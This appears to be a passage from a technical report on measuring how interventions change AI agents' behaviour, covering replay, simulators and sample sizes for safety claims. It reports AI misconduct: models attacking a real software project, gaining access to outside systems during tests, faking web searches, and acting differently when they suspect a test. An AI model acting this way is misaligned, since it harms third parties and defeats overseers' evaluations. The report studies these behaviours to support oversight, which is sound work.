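Suppose a run fails only if two steps both go wrong, and each goes wrong 30% of the time when redrawn. Redrawing either step alone rescues 70% of failed runs. Those two effects add up to 140%, but redrawing both steps rescues only 91%. The Shapley value avoids this double counting by averaging each step's contribution over every order in which the steps could be considered. Each step's value should be 45.5 percentage points here, and Shah's estimates for such a case were 44 and 45. Shah tested the method only on artificial examples with known answers.

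Steering at several steps can create the same problem in reverse. In the invoice example, the separate effects of steering the two choices (0.038 and 0.001) add up to less than the 0.058 from steering both. The Shapley values are 0.0475 for the first step and 0.0105 for the second.

### Using a few replays to correct many predictions

Replaying every run may cost more than the evaluator can afford. Meng and colleagues developed calibrated counterfactual replay to train a search agent that answers questions from several documents. At a saved decision, they run the agent's chosen action and an alternative, let the same agent finish both branches, and take the difference in score, D. A model predicts this difference as d for every decision. They replay each decision with a known probability q and compute

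estimate = d + (S/q)(D − d)

where S is 1 if they replayed the decision and 0 if not. Suppose the prediction is 0.10, the true difference is 0.16 and q is 0.25. Ignoring noise in D, the estimate is 0.34 for a quarter of such decisions and 0.10 for the rest, which averages to 0.16. As in doubly robust estimation, poor predictions cause no bias, as long as the evaluator fixes them before seeing the replays and records q correctly.

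The method carries over to steering if D is the difference between an intervened branch and its placebo, and d comes from a value model. The variance of the estimate is

σ²/q + (1/q − 1)(d − Δ)²

where σ² is the variance of D and Δ is the true difference at that decision. If both branches succeed about half the time, σ² is 0.5. With q = 0.1 and a prediction that is off by 0.1, the two terms are 5 and 0.09, so a better predictor would hardly help. The predictor helps more when outcomes involve little chance.

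Meng and colleagues tested the correction on 2,000 artificial decisions for which they could list every possible future. The correction reduced the root-mean-square error from 0.116 for predictions alone to 0.065 when every decision had the same chance of replay. These figures average 256 repetitions at each decision, so a single estimate would be noisier. Training with the method took about twice as much computation as ordinary training on the same amount of original agent text.

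Replay can't correct for errors in the measure of success. When the researchers corrupted 20% of the labels from the program that checks claims, the share of MuSiQue benchmark questions answered correctly with complete evidence fell from 36.8% to 30.2%.

### Checking that a restored state is faithful

A snapshot can seem complete but still be missing something. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools failed at random. A fixed program took the actions, so no language model added randomness. They restored each state five times and compared the continuations with one another and with the live run.

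| Tool failure rate | States where the five copies agreed | States where they differed from the live run |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 24 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| 20% | 24 of 24 | 20 of 24 |

The snapshots had omitted the environment's position in its random number stream, so all five copies started from the same wrong position and failed in the same way. Saving and restoring the position removed every mismatch. Comparing the copies with each other would never have revealed the error. The final grades would not have revealed it either, because the program retried failed tools and always reached the same result.

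In a reporting standard proposed in November 2026, Pakhomov and Nijkamp ask researchers to measure and publish how often restored and live runs agree. They found no such measurement for any of the replay methods they examined. Meng and colleagues report a similar check. They compared the restored fields and the next observation, and found no mismatch in 20,480 restorations on one task and 19,456 on another. With 95% confidence, the mismatch rate on each task is therefore below about 0.02%, but only for the fields they compared.

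Reconstructing one particular run requires an exact copy, including the random stream. Estimating an average effect requires only that restored runs have the same distribution of outcomes as live ones. The continuations should then use different random streams, because five that share one stream all get the same tool failures and so provide less information than five independent ones.

The model itself may not replay exactly. Shah notes that hosted models can give different outputs even at temperature zero, because the numerical results depend on which other requests the server processes at the same time. A local model that handled one request at a time with a fixed seed did replay exactly.

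### Which steps respond to an intervention

An evaluator could find the steps where steering matters most by replaying a run from every step. *From Uncertainty to Action* (October 2026) does this for 1,864 runs by Gemma and Qwen agents on three benchmarks, with about 82,000 continuations. It steers the agents by inserting messages into their context and doesn't change their activations. The messages contain the agent's own reflection, a critic's feedback, an action written by a stronger model, or advice based on past failures.

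The researchers compared 14 measures of the agent's uncertainty with the benefit of intervening at each step of failed runs in AppWorld, a set of coding tasks in simulated apps. No measure ranked the steps correctly by benefit. For the advice messages, the best measure's median rank correlation with benefit was 0.15, and every measure had a negative correlation in at least a quarter of the runs. Still, the step that the best measure ranked highest was the most helpful one more often than a randomly chosen step was.

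The best step also depended on the kind of message. Within a run, the benefits of any two kinds were only weakly correlated across steps (0.02 to 0.19). A steering vector's effects may follow a different pattern, so an evaluator can't use these results to decide where to apply one. The results do suggest that the agent's uncertainty is a poor guide to choosing replay points.

Such a sweep takes a lot of compute. For a 30-step run, continuing once from each of the first 29 steps takes 435 new steps, the equivalent of 14.5 complete runs. Testing four kinds of intervention takes four times as many, not counting any placebo.

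*Bridge Evidence* (Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee, 2026) used replay to test whether a score computed without running the agent can identify what mattered in a run. The agent, based on Qwen2.5-7B, answered questions by searching Wikipedia. The researchers deleted each document the agent had read, one at a time, reran the rest of the search and scored the change in the answer, the next query and the number of turns. They compared this causal score with a static one, which measured how much the document alone helped a model answer the question.

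Over 23,322 observations, the two scores had a rank correlation of −0.026. In one case, the agent had to name the party of Hawaii's sixth governor. A passage that identified the governor as Linda Lingle but didn't mention her party had no static value, yet it was essential because the agent needed her name to search for the party. A next-action test that only measured whether the passage made the right answer more likely would also have missed the passage's importance.

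Mukhopadhyay and colleagues classify 35.7% of the documents as "bridges", which helped the agent but not the static reader. This figure adds little information beyond the correlation, because two unrelated scores with the same averages would have produced 35.6%. The static score was also a weak test, since only 3.3% of documents improved the reader's answer. A different static score, based on search rankings, had a similarly low correlation with the causal score.

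The experiment had no placebo branch. The agent used greedy decoding, which reduces random variation but does not eliminate it. Any remaining noise in the causal score would push the correlation toward zero, so the true relationship may be somewhat stronger.

### What replay cannot restore

Replay works best when the evaluator controls everything the agent can affect. A snapshot of the agent's computer doesn't include another company's database, a website that has changed since the run, or the memory of a person who received an email. Even if the file system is restored correctly, the replay can differ from the original run because a login has expired or the agent checks the date.

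Some actions, such as sending an email or making a payment, can't be undone to try the other branch. Meng and colleagues recommend isolating the services that perform such actions or replacing them with reproducible imitations, and Shah excludes real tools with side effects. A simpler option is to stop each branch just before the irreversible action and count the attempt. This can measure how often the agent tries to leak a contract, but measuring what happens after it succeeds requires a simulator or a learned model of the environment.

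People can sometimes estimate what would have happened after an action that a recorded run doesn't include. Tang and Wiens (2023), in *Counterfactual-Augmented Importance Sampling for Semi-Offline Policy Evaluation*, propose asking experts for such estimates. In medicine, a doctor might estimate how a patient would have fared with a different treatment.

Adding these answers to the log as extra runs can bias the result. Suppose a log has one case from each of two equally common situations, and the outcome is always 1 in the first situation and 0 in the second. The true average is 0.5. If an expert annotates only the first case, the log then has two ones and a zero, which average 2/3. Tang and Wiens avoid this by splitting each logged case's weight between what happened and the expert's answers, so that every case still counts once.

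When experts have judged every untaken action at a step and all the weights are equal, the estimate for that step is the sum, over all actions, of each action's outcome (observed or judged) times its probability under the new policy.

The experts have the harder task, because they must predict what would happen if the intervened agent took an action that the original agent never took and then carried on. Suppose the original agent in the invoice example had never opened the customer's folder. If an expert correctly judged that the intervened agent would leak the contract in 15% of the cases where it opened the folder, the estimate would be 0.06, which is correct. If the expert instead assumed that it would behave like the original agent, they would put the risk at 10%, and the estimate would fall to 0.04. In tests on toy problems and a simulator inspired by healthcare, Tang and Wiens found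 that their method outperformed ordinary reweighting even with imperfect annotations. They did not test language models, and few experts could reliably predict how a steered model would behave after ten more steps.

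## Simulators and learned world models

A simulator replaces the environment when an evaluator can't safely run the real one or restore it to an earlier state. The intervened agent and the simulator take turns acting and responding until the run ends. A simulator can respond to actions that appear in no log, such as opening a folder that the original agent never opened. But the result is the closed-loop effect inside the simulator, which is close to Δ only if the simulator responds much as the real environment would.

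### Sandboxes, language models and world models

Developers build some simulators by hand, such as sandboxes, which are programs with their own files, databases and tools. Ordinary code updates these after each action, so a sandbox tracks its state reliably. However, *Towards General Agentic Intelligence via Environment Scaling* (2025) notes that building a faithful one usually takes a lot of manual work. Yap's prepared tool replies were a much simpler stand-in that kept no state.

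A language model can simulate the environment with far less preparation by reading each tool call and writing a plausible reply, though its replies may not reflect earlier changes or may include made-up facts. A world model is a network that researchers train on logged runs to predict how the environment responds. It doesn't need the environment's code, but it learns little about actions that are rare in the log.

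A survey, *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), warns that an agent may be able to complete a task in a simulator even if the simulated tools behave differently from the real ones. *MCP-Persona* (2026) checked for such differences by comparing 14 simulated tools from Lark, a workplace app, with 50 recorded calls to the real tools, half of which had failed. The state before each call was reconstructed so that both versions started from the same point. By two measures of text similarity, replies from the paper's code-based tools were about three times as close to the real replies as a baseline's were. The baseline tended to give generic error messages where the real server gave specific error codes. This can matter for safety because an agent may look for a way around a restriction if it reads "permission denied", but may just try again if it reads "error".

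### How small errors add up

Suppose that the total variation distance between the simulator's response and the real one is at most δ, whatever the history and action. By the same side-by-side comparison as for two agents, the chance that a real run and a simulated run have separated after T steps is at most

1 − (1 − δ)ᵀ

For an outcome between 0 and 1, the simulated average can be wrong by no more than this:

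| Error per step (δ) | 10 steps | 30 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.0% | 3.0% | 9.5% |
| 0.01 | 9.6% | 26.0% | 63.4% |
| 0.05 | 40.1% | 78.5% | 99.4% |

These are worst cases, and many errors are harmless, such as the wrong advertisement on a web page. But an error can make later errors more likely, because the simulator then continues from a history unlike any in its training data.

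Running both agents in the same simulator removes some of the error. If the simulator makes both agents succeed five percentage points too often, the difference between them is still correct. Errors in situations that mainly the intervened agent reaches don't cancel. In the invoice example, the 1,000 logged runs used to train a world model contain only about 20 examples of the customer's folder being opened. If the model leaves the contract out of half the folders it simulates, the simulated leak rates are 0.001 for the original agent and 0.030 for the intervened agent, so the estimated effect is 0.029 instead of 0.058. A comparison with the log would hardly reveal this, because the simulator would predict one leak per 1,000 runs of the original agent and the log would contain about two.

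### A diffusion world model for language-model agents

Liu and colleagues tested whether a world model trained only on logs could rank language-model agents. Theirs is a diffusion model, which generates data by starting from random noise and removing the noise in small steps. Earlier diffusion methods in off-policy evaluation served tasks such as controlling simulated robots, where the model can generate states and actions together because both are lists of numbers. *STITCH-OPE* (2025), for example, had the lowest error of seven estimators on the control tasks Hopper, Walker2d and Pendulum, though two others beat it on HalfCheetah. A language-model agent chooses its action only after it has read the observation, so Liu and colleagues make the world model and the agent take turns:

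1. An encoder turns a starting observation from the log into a list of 64 numbers.
2. A small network, the adapter, converts this list into eight soft tokens. These are vectors that take the place of words at the language model's input but needn't match any actual word.
3. The agent reads the soft tokens and writes an action, which the scaffold converts into one that the environment allows.
4. The world model starts from noise and produces the numbers for the next observation in 50 steps, given the history and the action.
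5. Other small networks predict the reward and whether the run has ended. If it hasn't, the process returns to step 2, for at most 30 turns.

The world model has 7.4 million parameters and was trained on 256 to 744 logged runs per benchmark. The benchmarks were HotpotQA (questions that require several documents), ScienceWorld (science tasks in a text game), ALFWorld and WebShop.

Liu and colleagues evaluated fine-tuned language models using logs produced by different models. They made five policies from each fine-tuned model by replacing 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of its actions with random ones. They did not test any internal interventions. They ran every policy in the real benchmark 64 to 128 times to get ground truth. The likelihood ratios between the evaluated policies and those that produced the logs spanned 16 to 30 orders of magnitude, far beyond what reweighting can handle.

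They scored each estimator by the rank correlation between its estimates and the real results, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse:

| Agent | World model | Fitted Q | Doubly robust | Direct | Importance sampling | Weighted importance sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.90 | −0.10 | −0.90 | 0.00 | −0.90 | 0.90 |
| ScienceWorld | 0.82 | −0.21 | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.97 |
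| ALFWorld, first agent | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.21 | 0.00 | −0.82 | 0.00 |
| ALFWorld, second agent | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.00 | −0.70 | 0.00 |
| WebShop | 0.90 | 0.00 | −0.20 | 0.00 | −0.90 | 0.90 |
| HotpotQA, two agents together | 0.81 | 0.12 | −0.64 | −0.45 | −0.52 | 0.13 |
| Mean | 0.82 | 0.10 | −0.15 | −0.07 | −0.61 | 0.48 |

Weighted importance sampling is the self-normalized version of reweighting. The direct estimate applies a fitted reward model to the logged situations and ignores what the new agent would do there, so it gives all five policies the same value. The world model was the only estimator with a positive correlation in every row.

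### Why the ranking result is weak evidence

Each of the first five rows ranks only five policies. A random ordering of five items has a correlation of 0.9 or more about one time in 24. The 95% interval for the first ALFWorld agent runs from −0.91 to 1.00. The last row ranks ten policies, and its interval is still wide, from 0.23 to 1.00.

The ranking task was also easy, because random actions almost always make an agent worse. Ranking policies by their share of random actions, without using the logs, would give a mean correlation of 0.95 with the published results in the first five rows. The world model's mean correlation in those rows is 0.82, and it doesn't beat this simple ranking in any of them. Liu and colleagues noticed the same problem in one of their baselines. The standard version of fitted Q evaluation scored about 0.9 everywhere only because the value its formula gives falls as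 the share of random actions rises, so they changed it. Steering vectors can't be ranked by dose in this way, since a higher dose can make behavior better or worse.

The baselines were at a disadvantage too. The logged agents used greedy decoding, which removes overlap, and the scaffold sometimes executed a different action from the one the agent wrote. In one ALFWorld run, the agent wrote "go to garbagecan 1." and the scaffold sent it to a cabinet. The likelihood ratios were therefore approximations. Fitted Q evaluation assumed that the agent always takes the action with the highest estimated value. The runner-up's mean of 0.48 is also inflated. Liu and colleagues attribute its high scores to ties that arose when tiny weights rounded to zero.

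For predicting Δ, an estimator also has to get the size right. Liu and colleagues publish the averages behind their correlations, which make it possible to compare the real and estimated drops in score when random actions replace all of an agent's own:

| Agent | Real score | Estimated score | Real drop | Estimated drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.165 | 0.508 | 0.100 | 0.144 |
| ScienceWorld | 0.141 | 0.589 | 0.125 | 0.111 |
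| ALFWorld, first agent | 0.153 | 0.554 | 0.153 | 0.013 |
| ALFWorld, second agent | 0.250 | 0.792 | 0.250 | 0.014 |
| WebShop | 0.073 | 0.484 | 0.041 | 0.026 |

The estimated scores are three to seven times too high. One likely reason is that the researchers repeated every successful run five times in the training data. The estimated drops are much more accurate on HotpotQA and ScienceWorld, and roughly right on WebShop. But on ALFWorld, the world model almost entirely missed the effect of making an agent act at random. An evaluator who used it to screen a harmful steering vector could have concluded that the vector had no effect.

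The results were also unstable. The published correlations use estimates averaged over five random seeds. With single seeds, the correlation for the second ALFWorld agent ranged from −0.50 to 1.00. On WebShop, halving the number of values that describe each observation changed the correlation from 0.90 to −1.00. Liu and colleagues found no consistent relationship between a world model's losses on held-out data and the accuracy of its estimates, so those losses could not reliably identify inaccurate models.

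The simulation didn't save much time either. Simulating five policies with five seeds took 75 to 225 minutes per agent, and actually running them took 50 to 200. The method's main advantage is that it avoids the side effects of real runs, but runs on these benchmarks have no side effects.

### Guidance that changes the environment

Liu and colleagues also adjust each simulated observation towards ones after which the agent's later actions would be more probable, which a real environment doesn't do. Suppose a search returns either a page of results or an error, equally often. After the page, both the logged agent and the new one always take the same next action, and after the error both choose at random among three. Considering only that next action, this guidance at full strength would show the page 75% of the time. Their simulations use a weaker, approximate version, but the bias has the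 same direction. It would tend to make confusing situations appear too rarely, and these are often the ones a safety evaluator wants to see.

The argument that this guidance recovers the new agent's behavior exactly, given a perfect world model, contains an algebraic error. The formula multiplies the two agents' action probabilities when it should replace one with the other. In the invoice example, the formula gives about a 1% chance of opening the customer's folder, although the intervened agent opens it in 40% of runs. The agent chooses its own actions during the simulation, so in practice the error enters only through the observations. Guidance still improved the ranking on WebShop, where removing it lowered the correlation from 0.90 to 0.30. It may be compensating for other errors in the world model, and there is no guarantee that it would do so for a steered agent.

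### Soft tokens and internal interventions

Soft tokens could also make an internal intervention, such as adding a steering vector, act differently in this simulator than in real use. This is an inference, since Liu and colleagues didn't steer any agent. A steering vector's effect depends on the activations it is added to. In real use, those activations come from the text of a web page, often hundreds of tokens long. In the simulator, they come from eight soft tokens, and the adapter is trained only to make the average of those eight resemble the average of the real text's word vectors, not to make the activations at the steered layer match.

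The match was poor even at the input. From eight candidate texts, the adapter picked the right one 72% of the time on HotpotQA but only about 10% on WebShop, where guessing would give 12.5%.

Soft tokens would affect different interventions in different ways. A vector added to every token would act on eight positions per observation instead of hundreds. Clamping a sparse autoencoder feature would shift the activations by a different amount if the feature's level differed on soft tokens. An intervention that switches on above a threshold might trigger too often or never. Pinto's half-effect doses shifted even between two ordinary text prompts.

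To test for this problem, an evaluator can run forward passes on a sample of logged histories, giving the agent the observations once as text and once as soft tokens, each with and without steering. If steering changes the action probabilities differently in the two formats, the simulator is unsuitable for that intervention. A world model that writes its observations as text would avoid the problem, but it would have to generate them token by token.

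### Language models as simulated tools

Two sets of measurements from 2026 support different conclusions about how well language models reproduce tools. *EnvSimBench* (Yi Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seven models could predict a tool's reply and every change to the environment's state, given the complete current state, the tool call and the tool's source code. Running the code supplied the correct answers for 400 calls in 167 environments.

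The models predicted the resulting state correctly at least 99% of the time when a call changed nothing, but only 10% to 23% of the time when it changed something. Their replies were often more accurate than their predicted states. GLM-5, for example, gave exactly the right reply to 81.7% of the state-changing calls but predicted the right state for 21.3%. On calls that changed at least three items, four of the models gave a perfect reply in at least half of the cases where they predicted the wrong state.

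Such errors are hard to spot in a transcript. A simulated mail server might reply "message sent" without recording the attachment, so a grader that checks the simulated mailbox for leaked contracts would find none. A safer design keeps the state in ordinary code and uses the language model only to write text.

The benchmark is demanding because it requires an exact match, and some values, such as timestamps, cannot be predicted without running the code. Half of its calls change three to six items, which may not be typical of real agents. The models in the main comparison also answered without extended reasoning, so newer or reasoning models may do better. But each test covered a single call with the correct starting state, whereas in a full simulation the model would have to work from its own earlier predictions, including any mistakes.

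OpenAI's researchers had better results with more support. In June 2026, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, described simulated tools for a coding agent, based on about 120,000 runs by the company's own employees. A second language model saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same run and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no special support. That rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulator also had:

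- the original run, so that identical calls could get identical results
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run commands
- a database of earlier tool calls and their results
- read-only access to network services

A continuation that looks real can still be wrong, as the mail server example shows. Williams and colleagues also point out that the original run helps less when the new agent takes a different path, so it would help least with a strong intervention. In their most relevant check, GPT-5.4 continued its own earlier runs with simulated tools and misbehaved at rates similar to those in the real data. This shows that the simulator worked for an unchanged agent. For GPT-5.5, the changed agent, they give predictions without measured rates for comparison.

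They did compare predictions with reality for ordinary ChatGPT conversations, where the change was a new model release. They cut off recorded conversations after a user's message, let the new model write the next reply, and measured how often it misbehaved in each of 20 ways. Across three releases, the predicted and real rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. For GPT-5.4, the predictions were no better on average than assuming the previous model's rates would continue, but they were better for 8 of the 11 behaviors whose rates changed by at least half.

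The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 continue its own conversations in the test system. They found that the largest errors came from differences between the test system and the real one. Starting from an older model's conversations never had an effect larger than a factor of about 2.5. However, these were single replies, and distribution shift has more time to build up over a long agent run.

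### Agents that notice the simulator

Even a simulator with accurate tools can mislead if the agent recognizes it and behaves differently. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify recorded conversations and agent runs as tests or real use:

| Source | Classified as a test |
|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% |
| Simulated continuations of real conversations | 5.1% |
| Standard evaluations, by type | 98.9% to 100% |

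Simulations that start from real logs therefore have an advantage over invented scenarios. These figures don't cover the simulated coding tools, which give an agent more opportunities to notice something odd.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had the reverse problem in July 2026, when Claude Mythos 5 treated a real person as part of a test. During a cybersecurity evaluation with internet access, the model tried to get malicious code into a real software project (UK AISI, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, 2026). To find out why, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the incident with simulated tools (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). They started from a summary of the run just before the attack and added as many as 16 pieces of evidence that the project's maintainer was a real person outside the test. They changed the agent's context and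 did not edit its activations directly.

With about four additions to the summary, Mythos 5 said more often than not, when asked, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But it still attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When the summary also contained a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Six of the seven models often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. An evaluator therefore can't replace a simulated run with questions about what the agent would do.

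The replays also show that agents are harder to compare when they differ in how often they suspect a test. Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked, but it mentioned more often in its reasoning that it might be in an alignment test, which may explain part of the difference. Järviniemi and colleagues excluded GPT-6 Astra from these results because it recognized the simulation too often. They recommend counting bad behavior as important evidence even when a model says its surroundings are simulated. Good behavior in a simulator is weaker evidence, because the agent might behave worse if it believed the situation was real.

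Steering an agent can change how often it suspects a test, which can distort the intervention's estimated effect. Suppose both the original and the steered agent break a rule in 6% of runs when they believe the situation is real, and never when they suspect a test. If the original agent suspects a test in 10% of simulated runs and the steered agent in 60%, their simulated violation rates are 5.4% and 2.4%. The intervention would seem to prevent more than half of violations, although it has no effect on violations in real use.

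*Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that steering GPT-OSS-20b along sycophancy-related features increased its evaluation awareness about as much as steering along scheming-related features did. An evaluator who steers an agent to be more agreeable might therefore also make it more likely to suspect that it is being tested.

One response is to suppress the agent's awareness of being evaluated. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tests this on a model that outputs a marker when it treats a prompt as an evaluation. Adding a statement to the system prompt that the scenario was not an evaluation nearly eliminated the marker. Steering the activations worked less well. A second steering vector would also change the agent being tested and could compound the effect of the first.

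Models can learn to detect steering. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera (2025) fine-tuned seven models to report when someone had added a vector to their activations. The best one detected 95.5% of vectors for concepts it had not seen in training, with no false alarms. The training also made the models more susceptible to steering. An agent that can detect steering could take it as a sign that it is being tested.

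### Validating a simulator on known interventions

An evaluator can find out whether a simulator is good enough by using it to predict effects that real runs have already measured. A suitable procedure would be:

1. **Measure real effects in a safe setting.** Choose perhaps 20 interventions of the kind the simulator will have to judge, and run each one in an isolated copy of the environment. Include random vectors, several doses of the same vector, ablations, and interventions known to make the agent worse. This is affordable for small agents like Yap's.
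2. **Keep the results away from the simulator.** Train and adjust it without them, then fix its settings and record its predictions. Pinto's failed prediction shows why this matters.
3. **Start with the original agent.** Compare its simulated runs with its log, including the length of runs and how often it uses each tool. A mismatch here is the simulator's fault, because nothing about the agent has changed.
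4. **Check single responses.** Replay real tool calls from the same starting state and compare both the reply and the resulting state. Test the actions that the interventions make more common separately, however rare they are in the log.
5. **Check the inputs to the intervention.** If the agent reads soft tokens or shortened text in the simulator, confirm that steering changes its action probabilities by the same amount as with real observations.
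6. **Measure awareness in all four conditions.** Compare how often the original and intervened agents suspect a test, both in the simulator and in the isolated real environment. If the isolated copy itself looks like a test, agreement between the two will not reveal the problem.
7. **Compare the sizes of the effects.** For every intervention, subtract the real Δ from the predicted one, separately for task success and for each kind of violation. A rank correlation isn't enough.
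8. **Compare the simulator with simple rules.** It should beat the assumption that nothing changes and the assumption that a higher dose always has a larger effect.
9. **Use the errors to set a margin.** If the 20 errors average zero with a standard deviation of three percentage points, a prediction for a similar new intervention has a 95% margin of about six points. The simulator could then detect a rise in violations of 20 points but could not rule out a rise of two.

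The margin includes sampling noise from the real runs, so a good simulator can look worse than it is when there are few runs per intervention. The margin also applies only to interventions similar to the 20. If a new vector makes the agent use a tool it didn't use under any of those, the evaluator needs real runs with that tool before trusting the simulator's estimate.

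## How many real rollouts a safety claim needs

Even a well-validated simulator has an error margin, and some safety claims need a smaller one. For those claims, the evaluator has to run the intervened agent and count how often the behavior in question occurs. A dozen runs can show that an agent is capable of a behavior, but showing that the behavior almost never occurs can take thousands.

### Runs without a violation

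Suppose an evaluator runs the intervened agent n times and sees no violation. If the true violation rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

We can estimate the cost of such a test from runs on Zero Energy, a simulated company network that AISI uses to test hacking ability. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 of its runs, which cost a median of $168 and took a median of 15.4 hours (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

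| Upper bound on the violation rate | Runs needed, with no violation | Cost at $168 per run |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | $9,900 |
| 1% | 299 | $50,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | $503,000 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | $5.0 million |

If an agent succeeds in all 12 of 12 runs, we can be 95% confident that its success rate is above 78%, which is good evidence of an ability. But 12 runs without a violation would only show, at the same confidence level, that the violation rate is below 22%.

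A test that allows no violations also rejects many safe agents. An agent with a true violation rate of 0.3% would fail the 299-run test 59% of the time. An agent needs a true rate of about one in 2,800 to pass nine times out of ten. The evaluator can plan a test that allows a few violations, but it must be longer because the bound rises to about 4.7/n after one violation and 6.3/n after two.

Repeating the same scenarios doesn't give independent evidence. Suppose the intervened agent always breaks a rule in 2% of possible scenarios and never in the others. An evaluator draws 50 scenarios at random and runs each one 20 times. If the agent never breaks the rule in those 1,000 runs, the formula gives an upper bound of 0.3%. But there is a 36% chance that none of the 50 scenarios is among the 2% where the agent breaks the rule. A sample of 1,000 different scenarios would almost certainly include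 some of them.

Testing many interventions and keeping the best one weakens the bound too. If 20 doses all have a true violation rate of 5%, there is a 63% chance that at least one completes 59 runs without a violation. The evaluator should therefore test the chosen dose again on fresh runs.

### Comparing two agents

To show that an intervention reduces violations, the evaluator compares two sets of runs, or arms, one for each agent. The usual formula for the number of runs per arm is

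n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two violation rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For a fall from 5% to 2%,

n = 7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.0196) / 0.0009 ≈ 585

| Change in the violation rate | Runs per arm | Cost of both arms at $168 per run |
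|---|---|---|
| 20% to 10% | 196 | $66,000 |
| 5% to 2% | 585 | $197,000 |
| 1% to 0.5% | 4,670 | $1.6 million |
| 5% to 4% | 6,742 | $2.3 million |

A large log of the original agent's runs can replace new runs of that agent. If the log shows that the original rate is 5%, about 330 new runs of the intervened agent are enough to detect a fall to 2%. The new runs must use the same mix of tasks, the same tools and the same grader as the log, because any other change would look like an effect of the intervention.

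### The price of a run and the price of a mistake

Whether a test is worth its cost depends on how much damage a wrong estimate would do. Suppose a developer wants to steer an agent to ask fewer questions. An estimate from logs predicts that the violation rate will stay at 2%, but there is a 10% chance that it would rise to 5%. Over 100,000 runs in deployment, that rise would add 3,000 violations, so the expected increase is 300. The test with 585 runs per arm would detect 80% of such rises and so prevent 240 violations on average. It costs $197,000, so it is worth running if a violation costs more than about $820. For an agent like Yap's, the same test would take only about eight hours on one GPU.

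The Zero Energy figures cover only a model's running costs and time. AISI also spent five months building the network. GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model, cost a median of $429 and took 42.6 hours. If each run takes 15.4 hours, 1,170 runs take about two years one after another, or about a week with 100 copies of the network.

Runs are also likely to get longer as agents take on longer tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR report that public models are quickly getting better at skills relevant to AI research, and that these skills are getting harder to measure. METR, a nonprofit, rates models by the length of the tasks they can complete, but it measures length by how long people need, which doesn't show how long the agent takes. The estimates are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler,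 2026) reanalyzed METR's data and found that a systematic error as large as the differences between people would change the estimated lengths by a factor of 2.3. Longer tasks tend to make real runs more expensive, but they also make reweighting less reliable, so the evaluator can't simply use logged runs instead.

Real runs can also do harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained access to other organizations' systems during tests. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it access. In an earlier post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed poor operational security as well as the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. An intervention that weakens refusals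 could make such incidents more likely, so the evaluator should check that the network is isolated before running the intervened agent.

The incidents also give a rough idea of how rare a serious failure can be. Anthropic's first review found three incidents involving six of 141,006 test runs, or about one run in 23,500, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic admits Claude isn't "perfectly aligned" after AI models went rogue* (2026). To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one such run, an evaluator would need about 70,000 runs, which would cost $11.8 million at $168 each. The rate among runs that had internet access may have been much higher.

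Reviewers also have to catch the violations. The first review missed a set of transcripts, one of which contained the fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the search flagged. This second review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. If a grader catches only 80% of violations, a test with no detected violations bounds the violation rate at 3.75/n instead of 3/n.

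### Using predictions to save runs

A biased estimate can still reduce the number of real runs if the evaluator uses it as a control variate, a quantity that varies along with the outcome and has a known average. The evaluator predicts the violation risk for every task in a large pool, runs the agent on a random sample of these tasks, and computes

estimate = (violation rate in the real runs) − b × (average prediction for the sampled tasks − average prediction for the whole pool)

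Suppose the agent breaks a rule in 3% of the real runs. The average prediction is 5% for the sampled tasks and 4% for the whole pool, which suggests that the sample happened to include too many risky tasks. With b = 1, the estimate is 3% − (5% − 4%) = 2%. If every prediction were ten percentage points too high, both averages would rise by ten points and the estimate would stay the same.

The best choice of b is the covariance between outcomes and predictions divided by the variance of the predictions. The variance of the estimate is then 1 − ρ² times what it would be without predictions, where ρ is the correlation between prediction and outcome. With a correlation of 0.6, the variance falls by 36%, and comparing 5% with 2% takes about 375 runs per arm instead of 585.

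This calculation assumes that:

- the evaluator draws the real tasks at random from the pool
- the predictor and b were fixed before the runs, or fitted on other runs
- the correlation is 0.6 for both agents
- predictions are free and the pool is very large

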